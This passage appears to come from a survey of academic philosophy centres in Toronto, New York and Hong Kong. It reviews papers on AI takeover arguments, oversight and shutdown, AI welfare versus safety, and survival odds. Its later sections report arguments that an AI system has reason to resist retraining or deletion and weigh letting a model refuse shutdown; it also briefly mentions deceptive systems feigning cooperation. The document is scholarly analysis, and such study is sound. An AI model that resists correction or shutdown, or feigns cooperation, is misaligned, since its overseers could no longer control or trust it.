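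A deeper objection to the second step is that states also look after people they do not need, such as pensioners and the severely disabled. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Defenders could answer that pensioners vote and have working children, and that Norway still needs its workers. Both answers are fair, but there is little direct evidence because no state has ever been able to do without nearly all its citizens. Nobody knows how far habit, law and affection would protect people once economic need was gone.

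People might also fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, where feedback only makes things worse. Jedlička expects movements for and against AI, conflict, and countries that take different paths. The expectation of very advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumor of bankruptcy can start a run on a sound bank.

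The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, including rules that require human oversight, higher taxes on AI and cultural norms against overly autonomous systems. They think these measures will mostly buy time, because countries and companies that give up the benefits of AI may lose to those that don't. But Jedlička is right that they do not explain when resistance would succeed, and on their own premises the timing matters a great deal. A general strike can stop a country that needs its workers, but it achieves nothing once machines do the work. Early opposition might therefore prevent the outcome they fear even if later opposition could not, which is a reason for people to act while they still have leverage.

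Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, might not call the outcome a catastrophe. At the institute's 2023 conference, he argued that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI agents autonomy one day. His argument would not answer the sixth step, however, because a person can welcome autonomous machines and still object to an economy in which people cannot afford food.

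As remedies, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence, limiting AI's influence, strengthening democratic institutions, and developing AI delegates that represent people's interests, similar to the agent advocates proposed at the MINT Lab. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. The paper identifies a serious risk and a plausible mechanism, but gives little basis for estimating how likely the risk is.

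### Alignment as a problem of present-day politics

Travis LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University, also thinks that fixing individual AI systems will not be enough, but he starts with systems already in use. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost, in place of the less political question of whether it is aligned. The paper is about alignment, so it would pass the strict test, but it appeared at FAccT. It lists only a Durham address, so this report does not credit it to Toronto.

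Like Hadfield, LaCroix begins with principals and agents. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial (2022)* had already made the comparison, using examples such as a car owner who hires a mechanic. The owner may be unable to judge the mechanic's skill beforehand, see what the mechanic does, or prove in court that the work was bad. Economists call these problems adverse selection, moral hazard and non-verifiability.

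LaCroix argues that misalignment can arise in three ways:

- **Objectives:** the system pursues a poor substitute for what people want.
- **Information:** people cannot tell what the system is doing or check its work.
- **Principals:** the system serves some people at the expense of others.

Predictive policing can involve all three. Software that forecasts crime from past arrests learns where police made arrests, which may not be where crimes took place. Residents cannot inspect it, and the communities it affects most have the least power to correct it. LaCroix expects such problems to grow as systems become more general and affect more kinds of people. He concludes that institutions must manage misalignment continually, by deciding how to set objectives, evaluate systems, and let affected people challenge the results.

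The account is most useful on the question of principals, where a system can work exactly as its owner wants and still wrong someone. It is less clear on information. LaCroix says that a system with a perfect objective may still fail to be aligned if nobody can monitor its outputs, but one could equally say that the system is aligned and people cannot know it. The difference matters in practice because people might have to retrain a misaligned system, but would need to inspect one that is aligned without their knowing it.

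His question also exposes a weakness in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which usually treats humanity as one group. The paper uses a cup of coffee to show how well the economy now serves consumers, and it acknowledges problems in the supply chain only in a footnote. A badly paid coffee picker might reasonably doubt that they have much influence to lose. But LaCroix's remedy has a weakness that Kulveit and colleagues have identified. Residents can challenge a policing system only if a court or council still has a reason to listen to them. His institutions may manage today's misalignment well and still lose their independence if the state comes to depend on AI for revenue and security.

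### Vold's analysis of existential risk

Vold examined the older worry, a takeover by a powerful system, with Daniel Harris. Early arguments for it tended to leave their premises implicit, so Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, set them out:

1. It is possible to build an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over every other form of intelligence.
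2. People may be unable to control such a system.
3. A system's intelligence is logically independent of its goals, so the system might have goals that conflict with human values.
4. AI systems are likely to adopt certain intermediate goals that are bad for people, such as acquiring resources.
5. So it is possible to build an AI system that threatens humanity's existence.

Critics such as Steven Pinker doubt the third premise because they think a superintelligent machine would understand that its designers did not want a catastrophe. Vold and Harris answer that intelligence here means skill in achieving goals. If facts alone cannot establish what anyone ought to do, as David Hume argued, a system could know everything about human wishes without sharing them. The argument also doesn't assume that the machine is conscious or malicious, since an engineer can flood an anthill to build a dam without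 wishing the ants harm.

Vold and Harris also explain why giving a machine good values is hard. People disagree about values and often describe them badly, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot to exclude his food. Even a perfect description of current values would preserve today's moral mistakes and might prevent moral progress.

They conclude that the risk is real but very low. This conclusion is less secure than the analysis behind it. They had said they would assess the arguments without assigning probabilities, and premises about what is possible cannot establish how likely it is. They also wrote at a time when, by their description, AI systems could work only in particular domains. General-purpose systems have since weakened one reason for confidence, though their existence does not establish that anyone could build a system with a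 decisive advantage.

Vold and Harris add that the threat would be only indirect. For them, a direct threat must be able to reach everyone, as a toxin spread through the atmosphere would. But in one of their examples, a machine restores ocean chemistry by using up a quarter of the oxygen in the air, and people suffocate. The loss of oxygen would reach everyone, regardless of the machine's goal.

They have better reason to call two other dangers indirect. Competing developers might cut corners on safety, making a loss of control more likely. Better surveillance might also enable one country to find another's nuclear submarines, and a government that feared losing its submarines could be tempted to strike first. That fear could be dangerous even if the surveillance did not work.

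Harris and Vold's (2024) chapter on catastrophic risk came out when Vold was already in Toronto, but Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence supported her work on it. It would therefore be wrong to credit the chapter to Toronto because of its publication date and her current post.

### The Artificial Consciousness Initiative

In 2021 Vold and Harris wrote that artificial consciousness was far off. Vold is now on the core team of the Artificial Consciousness Initiative with Christian Tarsney, who has written about the ethics of the far future, and Gwen Bradford, who works on well-being. The initiative's director, Andrew Y. Lee, is an assistant professor who studies the structure of consciousness, according to the University of Toronto. For example, he asks whether experiences come in degrees and have parts.

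The initiative belongs to the philosophy department. Weinberg describes its grant from Longview Philanthropy as large but gives no sum. Longview also joined two other funders in the *Consortium for Digital Sentience Research and Applied Work*, a call for research on the possible consciousness and moral status of AI, so the initiative's main subject has at least one established funder.

The initiative is too new for a count of publications, but its agenda gives some idea of where future papers would fall:

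| Subject on the agenda | Likely class |
|---|---|
| The nature, structure and indicators of artificial consciousness | Other philosophy, unless the conclusion is about moral status |
| What artificial experiences might be like, and whether they would feel good or bad | Mostly moral status and AI welfare |
| The welfare and moral status of artificial systems | Moral status and AI welfare |
| Ethical and safety risks from more capable AI | Catastrophic risk, alignment or near-term AI ethics |

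Only the last subject is likely to produce many papers for the strict count. The argument that Vold and Harris reconstructed shows why progress on the first three might add little to research on control, since a system can be dangerous without feeling anything.

In October 2026 the initiative was hiring postdocs. It seems to suit a philosopher of mind better than the Schwartz Reisman Institute does, but an applicant interested in catastrophic risk may want to ask how much of the grant funds the safety part of the agenda.

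## New York: the Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy

The Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy at New York University (NYU) studies which nonhumans matter morally and what people owe them. It combines AI welfare with animal welfare. Unlike Toronto's Artificial Consciousness Initiative, it has no separate research theme for safety.

### Money, staff and events

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher in NYU's environmental studies department, founded the center as a program in autumn 2022 and still directs it. It became a permanent center in autumn 2024 with an endowment of $6 million. According to Washington Square News, NYU's student newspaper, $5 million came from the Navigation Fund, which supports AI safety and animal welfare, and $1 million from another nonprofit, Polaris Ventures. If NYU spends 4 percent a year, the endowment will provide about $240,000, enough for one or two researchers.

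In June 2026 the NYU Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy listed five staff members: Sebo, a researcher, a coordinator, an administrator and a doctoral student. Several of them also worked for NYU's program on wild animals. The center advertised no openings that month. Its nine affiliates include the philosophers David Chalmers and Ned Block, as well as Sam Bowman, who studies how to control and evaluate language models.

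The NYU Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy's *Research Agenda* has four themes: which nonhumans matter, how much they matter, what people owe them, and how laws and institutions should change as a result. It applies these questions to both animals and machines. For instance, if elephants can suffer more than ants, could robotic elephants suffer more than robotic ants?

Studying animal and AI minds together lets researchers reuse methods, but some of these work badly for chatbots. Biologists look for signs of consciousness in animals, such as pessimism in honeybees. Similar signs are less informative in a chatbot because, unlike a bee, it was trained on millions of human descriptions of feelings and can produce the right words whether or not it feels anything.

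The center's events also cover both AI and animals. David Chalmers spoke in October 2022 on whether large language models are sentient, and an April 2024 conference launched a declaration on animal consciousness. The NYU Center for Mind, Brain, and Consciousness, a frequent co-sponsor, had two events on AI on its 2025 calendar. One presented findings from welfare assessments of Anthropic's Claude 4 models. The other was about whether an AI system could be a moral patient, a being that matters morally for its own sake. This was probably the talk in which Winnie Street and Geoff Keeling argued that researchers can, in principle, investigate AI welfare empirically. The Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy hosted a student summit on animal law in November 2025.

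### The argument for moral consideration by 2030

The center's central argument about AI is in *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030* (2023), by Sebo and Robert Long, a philosopher now at the research organization Eleos AI. It runs as follows:

1. Conscious beings, meaning those with subjective experience, merit moral consideration.
2. If a being has a non-negligible chance of being conscious, people have a duty to give it some consideration.
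3. By 2030, some AI systems will have a non-negligible chance of being conscious.
4. So people will have a duty to give some AI systems moral consideration by 2030, and should start preparing now.

Sebo and Long assume the first step and support the second with ordinary judgments about risk. Driving drunk is wrong because of the chance of an accident, even though most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone. A physicist should likewise consider a small chance that an experiment will create a black hole that swallows the planet. Sebo told 80,000 Hours that the standard should be whether there is a reasonable chance that AI systems matter, not whether they definitely or probably do.

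They count a chance as non-negligible if it is at least one in a thousand. Philosophers who think people may ignore tiny risks usually set the threshold much lower, between one in ten thousand and one in ten quadrillion, so this choice favors skeptics.

"Some consideration" can also mean very little. On one approach that Sebo and Long discuss, a being with a 10 percent chance of mattering gets a tenth of the weight it would get if it certainly mattered. People might still decide against it every time its interests conflicted with theirs.

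To support the third step, they list conditions that various theorists think a conscious being must meet. For each one, they estimate the chance that it really is necessary and the chance that AI systems will still fail to meet it in 2030. Multiplying the two gives the chance that the condition is a barrier:

| Condition | Necessary | Unmet by 2030 | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biological substrate, or functions that only living things can perform | 80% | 100% | 80% |
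| Embodiment: having a physical or virtual body | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Grounded perception: perceiving objects in an environment | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Self-awareness | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Agency: setting and pursuing goals | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| A global workspace, which makes information available throughout the system | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Higher-order representation: representing one's own mental states | 70% | 70% | 49% |
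| Recurrent processing: feedback loops | 70% | 80% | 56% |
| An attention schema: a model of one's own attention | 50% | 75% | 37.5% |
| An "X factor", for anything the list leaves out | 75% | 90% | 67.5% |

An AI system can be conscious only if none of these is a barrier. If the conditions are independent, the chance of that is the product of the chances that each one is not a barrier:

P = 0.20 × 0.93² × 0.51⁴ × 0.44 × 0.625 × 0.325 ≈ 0.00105

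This is about 1 in 960, just above the threshold. Sebo and Long chose these figures to show how skeptical a person can be and still reach one in a thousand. They think the true chance is much higher, and they give the claim that consciousness needs biological functions at best even odds.

### Changing the inputs

The result is easy to test, because anyone can put different numbers into the formula:

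| Change | Chance of AI consciousness by 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 960 |
| Biology is 81% likely to be necessary | 1 in 1,010 |
| Biology is 95% likely to be necessary | 1 in 3,800 |
| Biology is 50% likely to be necessary | 1 in 380 |
| Self-awareness and agency are each only 10% likely to be unmet | 1 in 290 |
| One more condition, with the same figures as agency | 1 in 1,900 |
| Exactly one of the last four named conditions is necessary, each with an equal chance | 1 in 260 |

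Raising a single input by one percentage point brings the answer below one in a thousand. The table therefore cannot persuade anyone who is already fairly sure that consciousness needs biology. To get an answer below a threshold of one in ten thousand with the other inputs unchanged, however, a skeptic would need to be about 98 percent confident of this.

The 70 percent figure for agency also looks high in 2026, now that agents like those that broke into Hugging Face have pursued goals over many steps. But a theorist might require more for agency than completing a long task, so the figure depends as much on the definition as on progress in AI.

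The assumption that the conditions are independent matters more than any individual estimate. Sebo and Long say it is very likely false, but they expect the conditions to support each other at least as often as they conflict, and they point out that the human brain meets all of them. This defense addresses whether one system could meet several conditions, but the probabilities that the conditions are necessary also depend on each other, because several conditions come from rival theories. Someone who accepts the global workspace theory has less reason to think that an attention schema is also necessary, and the last row of the table shows how much that can raise the result.

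The ten barrier figures are compatible with any probability from zero to 20 percent. The probability would be 20 percent if the other barriers arose only when biology was also a barrier, and zero if at least one barrier was always present. The calculation is a good way for two people to find out where they disagree, but it gives little support to any particular probability.

### Objections to the duty

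The usual objection to the second step is that giving consideration to machines that feel nothing can also do harm, because people may then neglect humans and animals who do feel, or relax their control over dangerous systems. Sebo and Long agree that both mistakes are serious, but they think that treating a subject as an object is usually worse than the reverse. They also think it is more likely, since people have long had an incentive to deny that the animals they exploit have feelings. They propose weighing interests by probability and looking for policies that benefit everyone.

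Weighing by probability creates a problem when there are many systems. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a model, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being conscious and, if it is, the same capacity for welfare as a person. Together they would carry as much weight as a thousand people. Because the copies are alike, probably either all of them are conscious or none are. If so, there is a 999-in-1,000 chance that people who made sacrifices for them would have helped nobody.

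Sebo and Long can reply that the copies may have much less capacity for welfare, and that people may give some priority to themselves in order to live well and keep helping others. Sebo faced a similar problem about insects in "The Rebugnant Conclusion" (2023) and held that utilitarians should accept such results in principle, though they might avoid some in practice. Many readers will take that as a reason to reject utilitarianism or to stop multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers.

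One of Sebo and Long's own qualifications raises a different difficulty. They say that if a being has a one-in-forty chance of mattering, and an action has a one-in-forty chance of harming it if it does, the combined risk is only 1 in 1,600, so people might be permitted to ignore it. The probability in their table that an AI system is conscious is 1 in 960. At that probability, an action would have to be about 96 percent likely to harm the system, supposing it was conscious, before the risk reached one in a thousand. The duty would then amount to little more than checking what an action might do.

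The duty becomes more demanding if the chance is higher. MINT Lab's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent work, cites experts who put the chance that conscious AI existed in 2025 at 4.5 percent or more, and the chance by 2050 at 50 percent. At 4.5 percent, an action would need only a 2.2 percent chance of harming a conscious system to reach the threshold. These forecasts are only opinions, but they make the one-in-a-thousand figure look cautious.

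### Objections to the forecast

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, made the main argument against the third step at the NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program in autumn 2023. He argued that nervous systems are special and that a conscious artificial mind would probably have to be more like a brain than many people suppose. He thought the features that matter may include metabolism and the synchronized rhythms of the whole brain, which ordinary computer chips lack. If so, a chip could simulate a mind perfectly without being a mind itself.

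Sebo and Long answer that nobody understands consciousness well enough to be confident about a requirement as specific as metabolism. They also cite a survey of a professional association for consciousness research, in which 67 percent of respondents thought that machines definitely or probably could be conscious in the future. The survey is weak evidence for their forecast, because respondents might have been thinking of machines built very differently from those of 2030. Their first argument is stronger. It also counts against confidence that computation is enough, but Sebo and Long need only a small chance that it is.

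One could also object that a system might be conscious but have nothing at stake, if none of its experiences felt good or bad. Many philosophers think that moral standing requires sentience, the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experience. Sebo and Long use consciousness as a stand-in for moral standing because they expect the step from no experience to some experience to be much harder than the step from neutral experience to pleasure and pain. They put off defending this claim, and the table has no row for it. If sentience is required, a reader who sees even a 10 percent chance that a conscious system would feel no pleasure or pain would have to lower the result below one in a thousand.

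Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that some agents built from language models may have well-being even if they aren't conscious. In a 2025 reply, Sebo doubts theories that leave out consciousness, but thinks that people who are uncertain about them may have to extend moral consideration even further, to things with only minimal goals. It would then be easier to conclude that some software deserves consideration, but much harder to act on that conclusion, since very simple programs might qualify.

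### What companies should do

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) turned this concern into advice for companies. It argues that some AI systems have a realistic possibility of being conscious or "robustly agentic" in the near future. Robust agency is roughly the ability to set and pursue one's own goals, and some philosophers think it is enough for moral standing even without feelings. Four of the ten authors listed NYU as their affiliation, and the center and Eleos AI jointly sponsored the work, so the center arguably deserves half the credit.

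They ask companies to take three steps:

- **Acknowledge** that AI welfare is an important and difficult issue.
- **Assess** systems for evidence of consciousness and robust agency.
- **Prepare** policies for treating systems with an appropriate level of moral concern.

None of these requires a company to believe its current models feel anything. A developer that found no evidence of consciousness could repeat the assessment with each new model and decide in advance what result would make it change its conduct.

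Anthropic has partly taken the first two steps. On the day the paper came out, Transformer's *It's time to take AI welfare seriously* reported that the company had hired Kyle Fish, a co-author of the paper, as its first full-time researcher on AI welfare. The welfare assessments of Claude 4 discussed at NYU in 2025 are an example of the second step.

Researchers have not settled how to carry out such an assessment. At the center's 2023 roundtable, Long, Patrick Butlin, Yoshua Bengio and Grace Lindsay presented a method based on scientific theories of consciousness. Researchers derive "indicator properties" from each theory and then look for them in a system's design. For the global workspace theory, for instance, they would check whether the system has a mechanism that broadcasts selected information to all its other parts. The method does not rely on the system's statements about itself,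 but its results can be no more reliable than the theories.

Asking a model about its preferences, or letting it choose between tasks, is easier, but training shapes both its answers and its choices. If a company trained a model to say that it was content, the model's answer would reflect that training and be very weak evidence about its welfare. The company also has a stake in the result. Evidence that a product might be conscious could attract publicity, but a duty to protect it could be expensive, so the direction of the company's bias is hard to predict. Outside assessors would help if they could see how the company had trained the model.

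Governments have done less. MINT Lab notes that the statement from the 2025 AI summit in Paris and Britain's plan for AI almost entirely omitted the subject, and that some American states have banned legal personhood for AI. Public support may also be limited. The center co-sponsored a 2025 survey of 635 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. Respondents favored introducing safeguards now, but supported protecting AI welfare less than protecting animals or the environment.

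### Can protecting people wrong an AI system?

In "Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?" (2025), Long, Sebo and Toni Sims examine how far the usual safety measures conflict with AI welfare. If anyone used such measures on humans or other animals, they point out, the ethical concerns would include constraint, deception, surveillance, alteration and death. The examples below show why each might apply to an AI system and why the comparison might fail:

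| Safety measure | Comparable treatment of a person | Why it might be different for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model on an isolated computer | Imprisonment | It may have no wish to be anywhere else |
| Testing it in a fake situation | Deception | It may keep no memory of the test |
| Reading its internal states | Surveillance | It may have no interest in privacy |
| Retraining its goals | Forced alteration of the mind | It may have had no stable goals before training |
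| Shutting it down | Killing | Its developers can save a copy and restart it |

Whether these measures would wrong a system depends on what it needs and what people owe it, which nobody yet knows. Long, Sebo and Sims conclude that there is a "moderately strong" tension all things considered, which seems reasonable. The differences in the last column could remove some of the conflict, but developers would first have to find out whether they were real, and they might urgently need to control a dangerous system before then.

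Others see a similar conflict. *AI Welfare Risks* (Moret, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning and restrictions on behavior could harm systems with welfare, and that safety and welfare are partly in tension. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) says the most obvious solution is to avoid creating systems that merit moral consideration, but that this may be unrealistic and the chance to do it may soon pass. A company that cannot tell whether its systems merit consideration cannot be sure it has avoided creating such systems.

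*Understand, align, cooperate* argues the opposite, that many of the best measures protect both people and AI systems. Better knowledge of how models work would reveal dangerous plans and might also reveal suffering. A system that shared its developers' aims would need less coercion. A system with different aims that could bargain with people would have less reason to hide or fight, and people would have less reason to use harsh methods against it. Sebo and Long add that models learn from human conduct, so people who mistreat AI systems may be teaching them to mistreat others.

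The point about bargaining is the most interesting, but it is also the least secure, because people can make a deal with a system only if each side can trust the other to keep it, and a deceptive system would have a strong incentive to appear cooperative. Some philosophers would go further and adopt a proposal from Hong Kong to give AI systems legal rights for the sake of human safety.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, questions whether human control and AI welfare are opposed. In a podcast interview quoted in *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact*, he suggests that an AI takeover could be worse for AI welfare than human control. The systems that seized power might not care about other AI systems, just as human conquerors have often mistreated other humans. If he is right, even someone who cared only about AI welfare would have a reason to support research on control.

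Some critics doubt that the general question is worth asking. Any two large causes will conflict in some cases and agree in others, so a developer learns more by examining particular measures. For example, saving a copy of a model before shutting it down costs little and leaves people just as safe, as long as the copy stays secure. Letting a model refuse to be shut down might protect its welfare but would remove shutdown as a safeguard. Philosophers could do much of their useful work by sorting measures this way.

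Other critics agree that AI safety and AI welfare conflict but think safety should take priority for now. They argue that humanity could correct its early mistreatment of AI systems later, but might never recover from losing control of them. This argument is persuasive when a safety measure prevents a catastrophe, but less so when the measure is merely convenient. It also assumes that people will want to correct the mistreatment after building an economy on it. The history of factory farming, which Sebo has studied for much of his career, gives some reason to doubt that they will.

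Long is also concerned about the danger. The safety risks discussed in *Robert Long on how we're not ready for AI consciousness* (Rodriguez, 2026) include misguided attempts to liberate agents that may be conscious.

### Where the center stands on catastrophic risk

The counts below include work on AI welfare only where it is also relevant to human safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety could be stretched to cover training that made a model suffer, and Harding also co-wrote *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*. But research on whether a model suffers would not help a funder who wants to protect people from AI.

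In March 2026 the center's publication list had 23 different items, two of them from before the program opened. Under the classification rule, applied to their abstracts, nine of the other 21 are about the moral status or welfare of AI and twelve are about other philosophy, mostly animals, infants and moral status in general. None is mainly about catastrophic risk, alignment or near-term AI ethics. Despite its title, "The Emotional Alignment Design Policy" (2025) is about designing systems so that people's feelings towards them match the systems' moral status.

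The strict count is therefore 0/21. The paper by Long, Sebo and Sims is borderline because much of its argument concerns safety measures, so the generous count is 1/21, or 5 percent. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has a strict count of 3 percent and the MINT Lab 17 percent. If AI welfare were classified as safety, the New York center would have 9/21, or 43 percent, and rank above both.

The ten further projects that the center listed as forthcoming or in preparation would not change this much. They include a sequel to *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* and a paper addressed to machine learning researchers, but none is mainly about catastrophic risk. The research agenda does include an alignment question, whether people should build AI systems that *prefer* to cooperate with humans instead of systems that humans can merely control. That question would be the natural starting point if the center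 wanted to do more on safety.

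## Hong Kong: the AI & Humanity Lab and the Hong Kong Catastrophic Risk Centre

Two universities in Hong Kong have philosophy centers that work on the risks of AI. The AI & Humanity Lab at the University of Hong Kong (HKU) studies how AI affects people and society. The Hong Kong Catastrophic Risk Centre at Lingnan University studies threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, war and climate change. Simon Goldstein, who co-wrote a proposal to give AI systems legal rights to make humans safer, has worked at both universities and is now at HKU.

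### The AI & Humanity Lab

Herman Cappelen, who works on language, concepts and AI, founded and directs the lab. Cappelen writes in *Philosophy of AI* that a "major grant" from HKU funds it. The philosophy department also has a Hong Kong Ethics Lab, and academics from other universities can apply to visit either lab, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Philosophy Labs@HKU*.

In June 2026 the AI & Humanity Lab's *People* page listed six principal investigators besides Cappelen. Four are philosophers, one is a law professor and one is a musicologist who helps run an international contest for songs written with AI. Only Goldstein names AI safety as a research interest. The lab's postdoc, Frank Hong, is also a research fellow at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that the lab lists as an affiliate. Seth Lazar, who spoke in Hong Kong about catastrophic risk in 2024, is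 a visiting professor.

Much of the lab's activity is teaching and meetings. Cappelen directs a master's program in AI, ethics and society. The lab ran a five-day summer school in Paris in 2025 with the University of London's Institute of Philosophy, and chose Venice for the 2026 school, whose theme is reasoning and agency in AI. Its newest research project, "After Consciousness", is a collaboration with the Berggruen Institute in Beijing on AI consciousness and what it would mean for society. The lab also supported a conference on global AI governance in April 2026.

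The AI & Humanity Lab's *News* page describes its postdoctoral post, which lasts two years, with a possible third, and is open to any specialization. Applicants propose their own project in up to five pages. The project could probably be about catastrophic risk, or about another topic such as AI and music.

### The Hong Kong Catastrophic Risk Centre

Lingnan University announced the Hong Kong Catastrophic Risk Centre in January 2022, describing it as the first in Asia to address catastrophic risks from pandemics, climate change, nuclear war, engineered pathogens and badly implemented AI. According to the university's *LU establishes Asia’s first Catastrophic Risk Centre* (2022), the center would prioritize partnerships with research centers abroad and collaboration within the university, and would also advise local regulators. It studies whether humanity will survive such threats, why humanity's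 survival matters morally, and what people can do to reduce the threats.

The center belongs to the philosophy department, where most of its members hold their main posts. Andrea Sauchelli, the director, works on personal identity, the philosophy of art, and the ethics of risk. In 2024 the associate director, Jesse Hill, worked mainly on luck and ethics. Among the fellows, Adam Gibbons studied how institutions could reduce existential risk, and James Fanciullo worked on well-being and population ethics, the study of how to compare futures that contain different people. Adrian Yee, the specialist on AI, was a research assistant professor with a post at the center itself. He writes about misinformation and military intelligence.

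Lingnan University lists two grants connected with the center, both led by Yee, without giving amounts. One, on machine learning and misinformation, ended in January 2026. The other, on the ethics and catastrophic risks of automated weapons, runs until late December 2026, and the university lists no later grant for the center. The center was recruiting a postdoctoral fellow in spring 2026, according to Lingnan University's *Postdoctoral Fellow, Hong Kong Catastrophic Risk Centre*.

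The center's teaching reaches more people than its journal articles are likely to. Its free online course on global catastrophic risks has eight modules, including one on AI, and drew more than 8,000 participants within months of its launch, according to Asia Research News' *Lingnan University in Hong Kong offers free online self-learning course on AI*.

### Four ways to survive

The best-known work on existential risk from Cappelen's lab starts with a short argument. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how either premise could be false and find four main possibilities, which they call survival stories:

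| Survival story | What saves humanity | Main difficulty | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Nobody can work out how to build such powerful systems | Talent and money keep producing progress | Work on less dramatic harms |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Each company and country gains by continuing | Use accidents to win support for a ban |
| Alignment | The systems' goals give them no reason to destroy people | AI systems and people compete for resources and control | Treat AI systems well, perhaps by giving them rights |
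| Oversight | People detect and disable any system that tries | Small risks add up over time | Improve monitoring and shutdown |

"Destroy" here also covers a drastic fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not a future in which AI systems govern and leave private life alone. The period considered is a few thousand years.

The case against oversight depends heavily on that long period. If the yearly risk of destruction were 1 in 1,000, humanity would have about a 5 percent chance of lasting 3,000 years. For a 90 percent chance, the yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 28,500. These figures assume that the risk stays constant, but AI might help people reduce it. If the risk began at 1 percent a year and halved every ten years, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 82 percent. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it would fall so steadily,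 because each new capability may bring a dangerous period before safety methods catch up.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that preventing an AI accident can increase the danger to humanity if the accident would have led to a ban. Suppose that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody halts development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They suggest that some safety researchers should work on turning accidents and near-accidents into support for a ban. They do not recommend letting accidents happen, since preventing any one accident may barely change the chance of a ban. They also admit that their precedents are weak. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill more than a million people a year and remain legal, and no lesson from an accident has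 yet guided technology for a thousand years.

### The chance that all four fail

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. Let F₁ to F₄ be the failures of the stories in the order of the table, and read the vertical bar as "given":

P(doom) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₁, F₂) × P(F₄ | F₁, F₂, F₃)

If each of the four factors is 50 percent, the chance of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. If each is 90 percent, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. A strong optimist who puts each at 10 percent gets one in ten thousand. Someone who places most hope in alignment might give the stories a 10, 20, 50 and 40 percent chance of success, so the chance of doom is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6 percent.

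Cappelen and colleagues also consider a hesitant pessimist, who gives each story a 5 to 25 percent chance of success, and put the resulting chance of doom at roughly 24 to 81 percent. The lower figure looks like a mistake, because 0.75⁴ is about 32 percent, while 0.75⁵ is about 24 percent.

The formula does not assume that the four failures are independent. Each factor is the chance that a story fails *given* that the earlier ones have already failed, so any connection between them is already in the numbers. The danger is that a reader will estimate each failure separately and then multiply. Separate estimates fix the answer only if the failures are independent:

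| Relation between the failures | Each fails with 50% probability | Each fails with 90% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6.25% | 66% |
| All four fail together or none does | 50% | 90% |
| They coincide as rarely as possible | 0% | 60% |

A shared cause can make it much more likely that all four stories fail. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that companies and countries end up in a fierce race. Each story has an 80 percent chance of failing if they do and a 20 percent chance if they don't. Each story then has a 50 percent chance of failing overall, but the chance that all four fail is (0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴)/2, or about 21 percent. That is more than three times what it would be if the failures were independent.

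Some such connections are likely. A race makes a ban harder to agree on and tempts companies to save money on oversight, while AI systems in conflict with people would be harder to align and supervise. Other connections make survival more likely. For example, an oversight failure that killed thousands of people might lead to a ban that had seemed impossible. Cappelen and colleagues say in their introduction that the challenges to each story are structurally independent, but they later acknowledge some overlap between alignment and oversight. A reader who now gives oversight a 50 percent chance of success should probably lower that estimate for a scenario in which no ban held and the systems turned out hostile.

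"AI Survival Stories" concludes that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence to rule out a significant risk, but this depends on what counts as significant. To bring the chance of doom below 5 percent, an optimist needs to give each of the paper's four survival stories only about a 53 percent chance of success. For 1 percent the figure is 68 percent, and for one in a thousand it is 82 percent, which would be a bold estimate for a worldwide ban that has to last millennia.

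*AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* praises starting from survival instead of destruction as a refreshing way to approach AI safety. People who dismiss the danger usually attack one particular story of disaster, and the taxonomy has the advantage of making them say what they expect to happen instead. But it can't itself raise or lower the probability of disaster. A critic may also reject the second premise without offering a detailed story, by denying that powerful systems with different goals would have to fight people. States with conflicting goals, for example, often deter each other. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues argue that people may be unable to deter vastly more powerful systems, and that over thousands of years states might well cause an extinction too.

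### Why each side might attack

If alignment is the best hope, *AI Survival Stories* recommends treating AI systems as partners. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) works out a legal version of that advice. Peter Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston, so HKU deserves about half the credit. Goldstein posted the article online in August 2024, almost two years before the *Virginia Law Review* published it.

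They consider AI systems with three features: goals that conflict with people's, the ability to anticipate what others will do, and moderate power. Moderate power means that people cannot reliably control the system, but it would still take a serious risk by fighting them. Under current law such a system is its developer's property. A company whose system shares 40 percent of its goals would rather run one that shares 80 percent, so it will want to retrain or delete the system it has. The system has a reason to resist, because either would prevent it from achieving its goals. If it resists, the police and the government will take the company's side.

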